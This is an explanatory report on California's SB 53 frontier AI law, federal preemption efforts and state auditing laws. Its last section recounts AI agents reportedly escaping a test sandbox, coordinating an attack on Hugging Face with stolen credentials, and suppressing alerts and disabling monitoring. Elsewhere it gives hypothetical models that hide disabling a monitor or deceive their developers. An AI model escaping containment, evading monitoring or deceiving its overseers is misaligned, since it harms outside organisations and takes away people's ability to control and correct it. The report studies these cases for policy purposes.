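SB 53 also revived CalCompute, a plan from SB 1047 for a public computing cluster that would give researchers some of the computing power that AI companies have. A 14-member consortium must deliver a design by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the Legislature funds it.

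### How SB 53 treats federal and local rules

Legislators expected Congress to act eventually and wrote SB 53 to fit around a federal law. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Cal OES can also accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if the federal one is at least as strict. A company that chooses to follow the federal standard then breaks California law if it fails to meet it. This lets the state enforce even voluntary federal guidance, as long as Cal OES has approved it.

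The transparency law overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This gave the companies, within California, the kind of uniform rule they have sought from Congress.

### What the Legislature cut

SB 53 was much stricter in the summer of 2025. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, from July, and the one from September show how much changed:

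| Subject | Summer 2025 drafts | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it caused death, injury or financial loss | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
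| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Changes to the definitions | By the Attorney General, through regulations | By the Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 |

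Only the last change made the bill stricter. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. According to the September analysis, the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

The largest loss was the requirement for annual audits, in which an auditor would have checked whether a company was following its own framework. The committee had delayed the requirement until 2030 because few firms could do such work in 2025, so dropping it gave companies no short-term relief but removed the main way of verifying what they publish. The state now depends on employees who speak up, outside observers who compare a company's documents with its conduct, and the Attorney General. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's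 *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Even after the cuts, the Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They said a $1 million fine was too much for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also said 15 days might be too short to investigate an incident, which the law partly addresses by letting a company file an amended report later. They made a stronger point against the revenue threshold, quoting the governor's own experts.

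Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill. It wrote to the committee that SB 53 avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and would formalize what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. It argued that a legal duty was still needed because competition gives companies a growing incentive to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and the duty stops them from doing so quietly. SB 53 still lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and the reason.

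### One developer's year

Suppose a company earned $800 million in 2026 and has begun to train a model that will use 2 × 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer from the start of training, before it has anything to sell. In 2027 its year could look like this:

- January: the company publishes its framework. It also gives its safety staff written notice of their rights as whistleblowers.
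- March: engineers have been using an early version of the model to write code. The company sends Cal OES a summary of its assessment of the risks, the first of four in the year.
- May: it releases the model and publishes a transparency report the same day. When it releases an improved version in August, it has to decide whether the modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Its own framework contains the criteria.
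- July: it decides that its rule for when a model needs extra security is too strict, and relaxes it. Within 30 days it must publish the new version and explain the change. It does not need the state's permission.
- September: on the 1st, staff find that a model has switched off a monitoring tool and hidden what it did. The company must judge whether this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If so, its report must reach Cal OES by the 16th. If someone's life is in immediate danger, it must also warn the authorities by the 2nd.
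- December: it checks that it has reviewed the framework at least once during the year.

If the company released its model without a transparency report and skipped two quarterly summaries, the maximum penalty for the three violations would be $3 million, less than 0.4 percent of its revenue. Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $150 million on computing could have owed $15 million for a first violation that killed someone, plus damages.

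If its revenue were $400 million, the same company would not need a framework or quarterly summaries. It would still have to publish the shorter transparency report, report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules.

### What came from privacy law, and what did not

Most of SB 53 has a counterpart in the privacy laws that California had passed since 2002.

| Feature | Privacy law | SB 53 |
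|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Since 2003, websites must post a privacy policy and follow it | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Incident notice | Since 2002, organizations must tell the people whose data someone has stolen, and since 2012 the Attorney General about larger breaches | Developers must tell Cal OES, which keeps the reports confidential |
| Risk assessment | From 2028, businesses must confirm to the privacy agency that they have done one | Large developers summarize theirs in public at release, and to Cal OES for internal use |
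| Revenue threshold | $25 million in the 2018 act, or one of two other tests | $500 million, on top of the computing threshold |
| Enforcement | The Attorney General and, since Proposition 24, a dedicated agency | The Attorney General |

The privacy law's requirement to publish a policy carried over most directly to the AI law. Under both laws, the company chooses its own rules and the state punishes it for breaking them. The AI law is stronger in some ways. For example, a website has 30 days after a warning to post a missing policy, but an AI developer gets no grace period. Both laws are weak in that a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

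Incident notice changed more between the breach law and SB 53. The breach law requires companies to notify the people affected, who can then watch their bank accounts. SB 53 requires developers to report to officials instead, because a person can do little with the news that a model has deceived its developer. Kesari's study found that breach laws were also more effective when they required notice to officials. But the SB 53 reports are secret, and the public will see AI incidents only in an annual report that doesn't name companies. This removes the kind of outside pressure that led ChoicePoint to notify people beyond California.

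Some parts of privacy law did not carry over to SB 53, which gives no rights to individuals other than whistleblowers. A Californian can ask a data broker to delete their file, but there is no comparable file to request for a future cyberattack, and the eventual victims may have no relationship with the developer. Injured people cannot sue under SB 53, though other laws may still allow them to.

California also did not create a dedicated agency. The vetoed SB 1047 would have created the nearest thing to one, the Board of Frontier Models. SB 53 divides the work among the Department of Technology, the Attorney General and Cal OES, which mostly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. None of them has the privacy agency's general power to write detailed rules, audit companies and impose fines. Cal OES must review the incident reports it receives, but the act does not require it to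 investigate them.

The transparency law's penalties do not grow with the number of people affected, as they do under privacy law. A frontier developer that broke a promise to guard against biological weapons could owe $1 million for the violation, however many people it had endangered. The privacy formula would be hard to apply to a risk that has not yet harmed anyone. SB 1047 had avoided this problem by tying the penalty to the cost of training the model, but legislators did not reuse that method.

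SB 53 is also easier to weaken than the privacy law, which voters protected through Proposition 24. The Legislature can amend SB 53 by an ordinary vote.

### The first year

The first allegation of a violation came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, said the framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

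OpenAI denied breaking the law, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, one of the law's sponsors, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

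OpenAI's reading may be wrong, and good faith alone would not protect it from a charge of failing to follow its framework. SB 53 has a good-faith exception only for false statements, which must also have been made on reasonable grounds. But the dispute would be difficult to bring to court because the Attorney General would first have to prove what the framework required. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no similar rule for safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warned before the law took effect that it was unclear what would count as a violation. Until a court decides a case, a vaguely worded framework is safer for the company than a precise one.

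The confidential summaries of internal use are also loosely defined. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found little guidance on what companies should disclose about models they use only in-house. It proposed four categories: what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is responsible. Without a standard like this, Cal OES may receive summaries it cannot compare.

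Singer, Bateman and colleagues called SB 53 a critical first step, but concluded in November 2026 that California still had to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government received enough information on serious incidents. One of the writers, Cuéllar, had helped lead the 2025 working group and has since joined Anthropic, so they are not detached judges. But some companies have made similar criticisms. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, asked the state in August 2026 to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

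Official evidence about the law is still scarce. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES and the Attorney General must publish yearly figures on incident reports and whistleblowers. By the same date, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether the law's definitions need updating. The computing threshold will probably be the hardest question. The Assembly committee noted in 2025 that training was becoming more efficient, so a model trained with less computing power than the threshold might become capable of catastrophic harm.

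## 2025 and 2026: federal attempts to override state AI laws

While California legislators were writing SB 53, Republicans in Congress were trying to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That attempt failed, and so did another a few months later. The Trump administration then turned to lawsuits, funding conditions and federal agencies. By early December 2026 it had helped stop a bill in Utah and joined a lawsuit against a Colorado law that the state later weakened, but it had not overridden any of California's AI laws.

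### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. States would have had to pause their AI laws to qualify for additional subsidies from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet networks.

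The opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the plan would undermine state laws on child safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, including Tennessee's ban on AI imitations of musicians' voices. Critics said states might still be unable to enforce an exempt law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

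Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The opposition was narrower than that count suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal after the deal collapsed, and said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, identified the proposal's main weakness when he said it would have stopped states from protecting people while offering no federal protection in return.

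That November David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Steve Scalise, the House Majority Leader, tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. They hoped to head off new rules in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

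### What the December 2025 order can do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 nine days later. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of "50 different regulatory regimes" and calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A president can give instructions to federal officials, and this order gives them four kinds of work:

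- Lawsuits: the Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the Justice Department set it up in January 2026. It can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that an existing federal law preempts it.
- Money: the Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States on the list would lose access to BEAD funds left over after paying for network construction, which Broadband Breakfast estimated at $21 billion nationwide. Other agencies must consider withholding grants from states that enforce such laws.
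- Agency action: the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FTC must explain when federal law on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful output.
- Legislation: two presidential advisers must draft a national framework for Congress to enact.

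None of these steps cancels a state law, because an executive order is not a statute. The task force has to persuade a judge, who will apply the Constitution and existing federal statutes. Commerce can withhold broadband money only as far as the law that created the program allows, a limit written into the order. An agency can override state rules only if Congress has given it authority to regulate the subject, and it is doubtful that the FCC has that authority over AI models. By its own terms, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that breaks SB 53 could not cite it as a defense.

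Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, has made this argument against each federal step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The article lists the order, a legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement as the main attempts of the past year. It does not mention a published Commerce list, which was due on 11 March 2026. The broadband condition applies to the laws on that list, and the FCC's deadline runs from its publication.

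The White House framework, released on 20 March 2026, repeated the call for a minimally burdensome national standard. EPIC called the framework "light on protection". On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. A policy statement gives an agency's interpretation of the law, and courts can interpret the law differently.

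The administration has had more success with persuasion. Utah's HB 286, written by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, closely resembled SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same deadline for reporting incidents. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill.

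### How far the child-safety exemption reaches

The order's exemption for child-safety laws applies only to its section on legislation, which forbids the president's advisers from proposing that Congress preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure, or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The sections on lawsuits, broadband money and grants contain no such exemption, although news coverage often described the order as exempting child-safety laws in general.

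The Justice Department could therefore sue over SB 1119, California's 2026 chatbot law, without violating the order. That would be an odd choice, since the order also calls for a national framework that protects children, and the main House bills have kept state protections for minors. The chatbot and design code laws are thus among the California AI laws least likely to face federal preemption, though companies can still challenge them under the First Amendment.

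SB 53 is much more vulnerable to federal override. The order directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers "to disclose or report information", and disclosure and reporting are most of what SB 53 requires. The FCC standard would cover the same subject. If Congress or a court sided with the administration, frontier safety rules would be among the first state AI rules to be overridden.

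### The Colorado case

Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024 and due to take effect on 30 June 2026, would have required companies that develop or use AI systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause.

The Justice Department asked to join the suit with its own equal-protection claim. It argued that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, such as races or sexes, while allowing some discrimination intended to advance diversity. This was the administration's first legal action against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

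Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines because legislators might change the law. A magistrate judge agreed and protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on the injunction. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which relies mainly on notices to consumers. It removed many of the disputed provisions and may have made some or all of the claims moot, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

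The administration got a weaker law without having to prove its case. It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed, because Polis had publicly supported the ten-year moratorium and Colorado had amended the law before. The result also gives little guidance about California, because SB 53 does not regulate discrimination, so the equal-protection argument would not apply to it.

By early December 2026, the Justice Department was not known to have sued over any of California's AI laws. In November it announced a task force on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, which absorbed the department's earlier AI task force. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* lists duties that mostly involve coordinating criminal and civil enforcement and do not include challenging state laws.

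### New York, Illinois and the "patchwork"

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. As passed, it would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to an amendment that later brought it into line with SB 53.

The two states' laws still differ in some ways. When Hochul signed New York's act, she said that developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that repeat violations could cost them up to $3 million. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies, which gives it a more specialized regulator than California has.

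Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill in spring 2026, shortly before two members of Congress published a national proposal, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Hendrix (2026) noted in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the proposal's rules for developers appear to draw on all three state laws.

The complaint about 50 conflicting regimes is therefore weak for frontier models. Three states had frontier-model laws by the autumn of 2026. A developer can write one safety framework and meet both New York's and California's deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The main burden comes from smaller differences, such as two definitions of an incident or two offices asking different questions about the same event. Developers also worry that the laws could diverge, because each legislature can amend its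 own at any time.

The complaint about inconsistent state laws is stronger for consumer products. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, said that some states require companies to verify users' ages while other rules restrict collecting or keeping the personal data needed to do so. He also warned that each state could define an AI product differently (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

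The main federal bills would preempt state rules on how companies develop frontier models, where state laws are most alike, but leave in place many of the rules on how products treat users, where state laws vary most. That choice makes sense if the aim is to keep states from adopting much stricter safety laws later, but it would do little to simplify compliance for a company that sells chatbots to the public.

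### Arguments over a single national rule

Companies want a single set of national rules because they offer the same model in every state. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz in 2025 that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Schruers argues that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and may lead some services to withdraw from certain states. Supporters of a national standard also say that differing state laws slow American companies in their competition with China.

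CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate is weak evidence because it depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. Concern about small businesses also has little bearing on frontier laws, which put few duties on smaller developers.

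A better reason for a national rule is that the worst risks cross state lines. An attack on a power grid or a weapon made with a model's help could hurt people in states whose voters had no say in California's law. Even Fiefia, who wrote Utah's bill and opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

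Opponents of preemption answer that Congress has had years to write such a rule and has not done so. They also want states to be able to try different approaches so that Congress can adopt what works, as it could now with the incident reports and published frameworks that California introduced. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state laws. They warned that technology companies would use it in court to get other state laws struck down. Fiefia told a panel that December that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

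Many opponents would accept a federal law that sets minimum standards and lets states go further. Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, which would give states less reason to write their own. Industry groups fairly object that states could still add duties under such a law, so companies would have no assurance that the rules would stay uniform. California officials and business groups had the same disagreement over the federal privacy bills of 2022 and 2024.

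### Congress from June to December 2026

The dispute over a floor changed the leading House bill. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it paired preemption of state laws with federal rules. It would have required large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", and it used SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic risk.

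The draft was stricter than SB 53 on audits and penalties. Licensed auditors would have checked each large developer every six months, and the maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A 30-day violation could have cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

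In return, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the draft would reach California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the part of SB 942 on watermarking AI content. Her office said the bill would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Californians would probably have had better protection at first, but their Legislature could not have strengthened it if the federal rules proved inadequate.

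The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills in July. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, contained the draft's safety rules and barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would preempt only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by early December.

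Two other proposals appeared around the same time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three on 4 December and found that none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
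| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on the same kind of outside body as California's SB 813. SAFE AI goes further than any state law. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and it would let the government require human oversight of AI research. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and state laws would be the main rules until then.

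Under a federal floor, someone would also have to decide which law is "more protective". If a federal law required audits and gave companies 30 days to report an incident, California's 15-day deadline would clearly survive. A state law that required faster reports but let companies keep more of them secret would be harder to classify, and courts would probably have to decide.

In late November, House Republicans were still trying to pass a lighter-touch bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Obernolte said negotiators had made significant progress, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The bill would give a federal AI standards center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join his party's House leadership in January, has said he would reject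 a bill that stops states from exceeding federal standards. He also wants a vote on his AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system.

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They can block any bill that overrides stricter state laws, but they cannot easily pass their own, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In September Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", but his administration has since moved closer to the Democrats' position on audits. It has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, which SB 53 does not require.

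## 2026: the rogue-agent attacks and California's response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another company. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps without waiting for instructions. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but its reporting rules apparently did not cover the attack. By the end of November, California had enacted two laws on AI auditors, the Attorney General had sued OpenAI, and a state report had recommended giving officials the power to shut down a dangerous model.

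### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no connection to outside systems. Agents running on these models reached the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents took part and coordinated their actions, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit in November. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

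OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were already outside the test environment and misusing other organizations' resources. He also alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models.

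Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and on 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web.

### Why the attack was apparently not reportable

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to Cal OES. The state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold, as Pho reported in September. The table compares each part of the definition with what happened.

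| What SB 53 makes reportable | The Hugging Face attack | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | No known theft of OpenAI's weights and no reported injuries | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the dangers the law lists, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
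| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries | No |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is unclear whether they deceived the company to do so | Arguable |

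The fourth category comes closest. Hacking another company is strong evidence of a higher risk, and the exception for tests probably would not apply unless OpenAI had designed the test to provoke deception. But a model can escape through a technical flaw without deceiving anyone. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which fits the fourth category better. The public cannot tell whether the company also reported this to Cal OES, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential.

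The reporting requirement in a summer 2025 draft of SB 53 covered a loss of control that caused financial loss, but legislators removed those words before passing the bill. The attack would probably have been reportable under that draft, because Hugging Face must have spent money investigating and repairing the damage.

The vetoed SB 1047 would also have come closer to covering the attack, because its reportable incidents included models acting on their own. Senator Scott Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted that bill. He has a good case on reporting, but SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack, since it would still have let OpenAI train and test the models.

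### Powerful models below the computing threshold

Even with a broader list of incidents, SB 53 would still miss some, because it covers only those involving frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

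SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward the threshold. If Kaplan's figures do too, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic could then release one of them without a transparency report, and would not have to report an incident involving it, however serious. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold.

Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a rival with better algorithms trains a more capable one with 8 × 10^25. Both models trick their developers into turning off a monitoring system. The first company may have to tell Cal OES within 15 days, but the second has no such duty.

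A lower threshold would cover more of the powerful models but also more of the weak ones. Legislators could instead define a frontier model by what it can do, but a developer would not know whether the law applied until it had tested the model.

### What OpenAI asked for in August

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

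OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face attack because it does not require an injury. Extending SB 53 to models in training would not have been enough, since the law's list of incidents already covers unreleased models. But OpenAI's definition might not cover an agent that used a stranger's computers without touching confidential information, or one that broke into its own developer's systems. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents did both.

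Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who had criticized OpenAI over SB 53 in February, welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting reasonable rules. He noted that some companies now asking for regulation had recently tried to overturn most state AI laws.

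The request came ten days before the end of the legislative session, and the Legislature did not change SB 53's definition of an incident.

### SB 813 and AB 1405: who may audit an AI company

Newsom signed two AI auditing laws on 9 September 2026, but neither began as a response to the attack. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, and its companion, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, was already in the Legislature before July. The laws create two levels of auditor, which Mondaq describes in detail.

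AB 1405 sets the basic level. It applies to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029 nobody in California may offer, sell or carry out such an audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration. The law also regulates how auditors work:

- Independence: auditors cannot accept a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment. They cannot review their own earlier work. They also cannot assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company within the previous 12 months.
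- Reports: each report must describe the problems found, how to fix them, whether the company followed its own safety standards, and the limits of the audit. Auditors must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.
- Enforcement: the agency can investigate an auditor, remove it from the registry, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

The child safety audits that SB 1119 requires of chatbot companies appear to fit this definition. The first are due by January 2029, when registration becomes mandatory.

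SB 813 creates the higher level of auditor, the independent verification organization. An auditor that wants this status must show the agency that it can assess AI risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. Once approved, it must report each year on its methods, its governance and any funding that could affect its independence. The agency must let companies reuse earlier audits done under substantially similar standards.

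Neither law requires an AI developer to hire an auditor, but SB 813 offers a legal incentive to do so. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, the company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. For example, if a model helped a criminal break into a hospital's computers and the hospital sued the developer for negligence, the developer could tell the jury that an approved organization had examined the model's safeguards. The jury could treat this as evidence of care but still find the developer liable, perhaps because it had ignored the auditor's warnings. It is unclear how much weight a court would give an audit.

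The original bill offered companies far more. It would have given them civil immunity for harms caused by models that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Under that version, the hospital could have lost its case no matter how serious its losses were. The private bodies would have needed the Attorney General's approval, but companies would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient body.

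By July 2026 the bill had changed again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would have written one set of standards for compliance with state law and another for systems that substantially exceeded it. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it. The final law has the Government Operations Agency set the criteria for approving verifiers.

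The committee's staff also described a change in Anthropic's position. In 2024 the company expected the law to require outside testing eventually but thought it was too early to know what standards would work. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers.

A voluntary system is weakest where the state needs it most. A careful developer loses little by inviting an auditor in, whereas a careless one may prefer not to create a written record of its faults. The state will also take time to build the system, although Newsom's September order moved some deadlines forward by about a year:

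- by 1 May 2027, the agency must publish the criteria and procedures for verification organizations;
- by 1 December 2027, it must open the registry of auditors;
- from 1 January 2029, unregistered auditors may no longer do covered audits.

### The September executive order

Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 nine days after the auditing laws. Besides setting those deadlines, it asked the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES for advice on changing the state's AI safety laws. The agencies had to consult national experts and answer by 16 November. The order, which the California Governor's Office published in full, lists four possible changes:

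- placing verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers to carry out periodic audits;
- having outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and regular checks that it works;
- adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the events that developers must report, including the recent ones.

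In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to stop it in time.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required a means of shutdown and outside audits. He had never fully defended SB 53, the milder law he signed in its place. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, quotes him as saying it "does a little, not enough". Newsom's order cited agents that had hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI.

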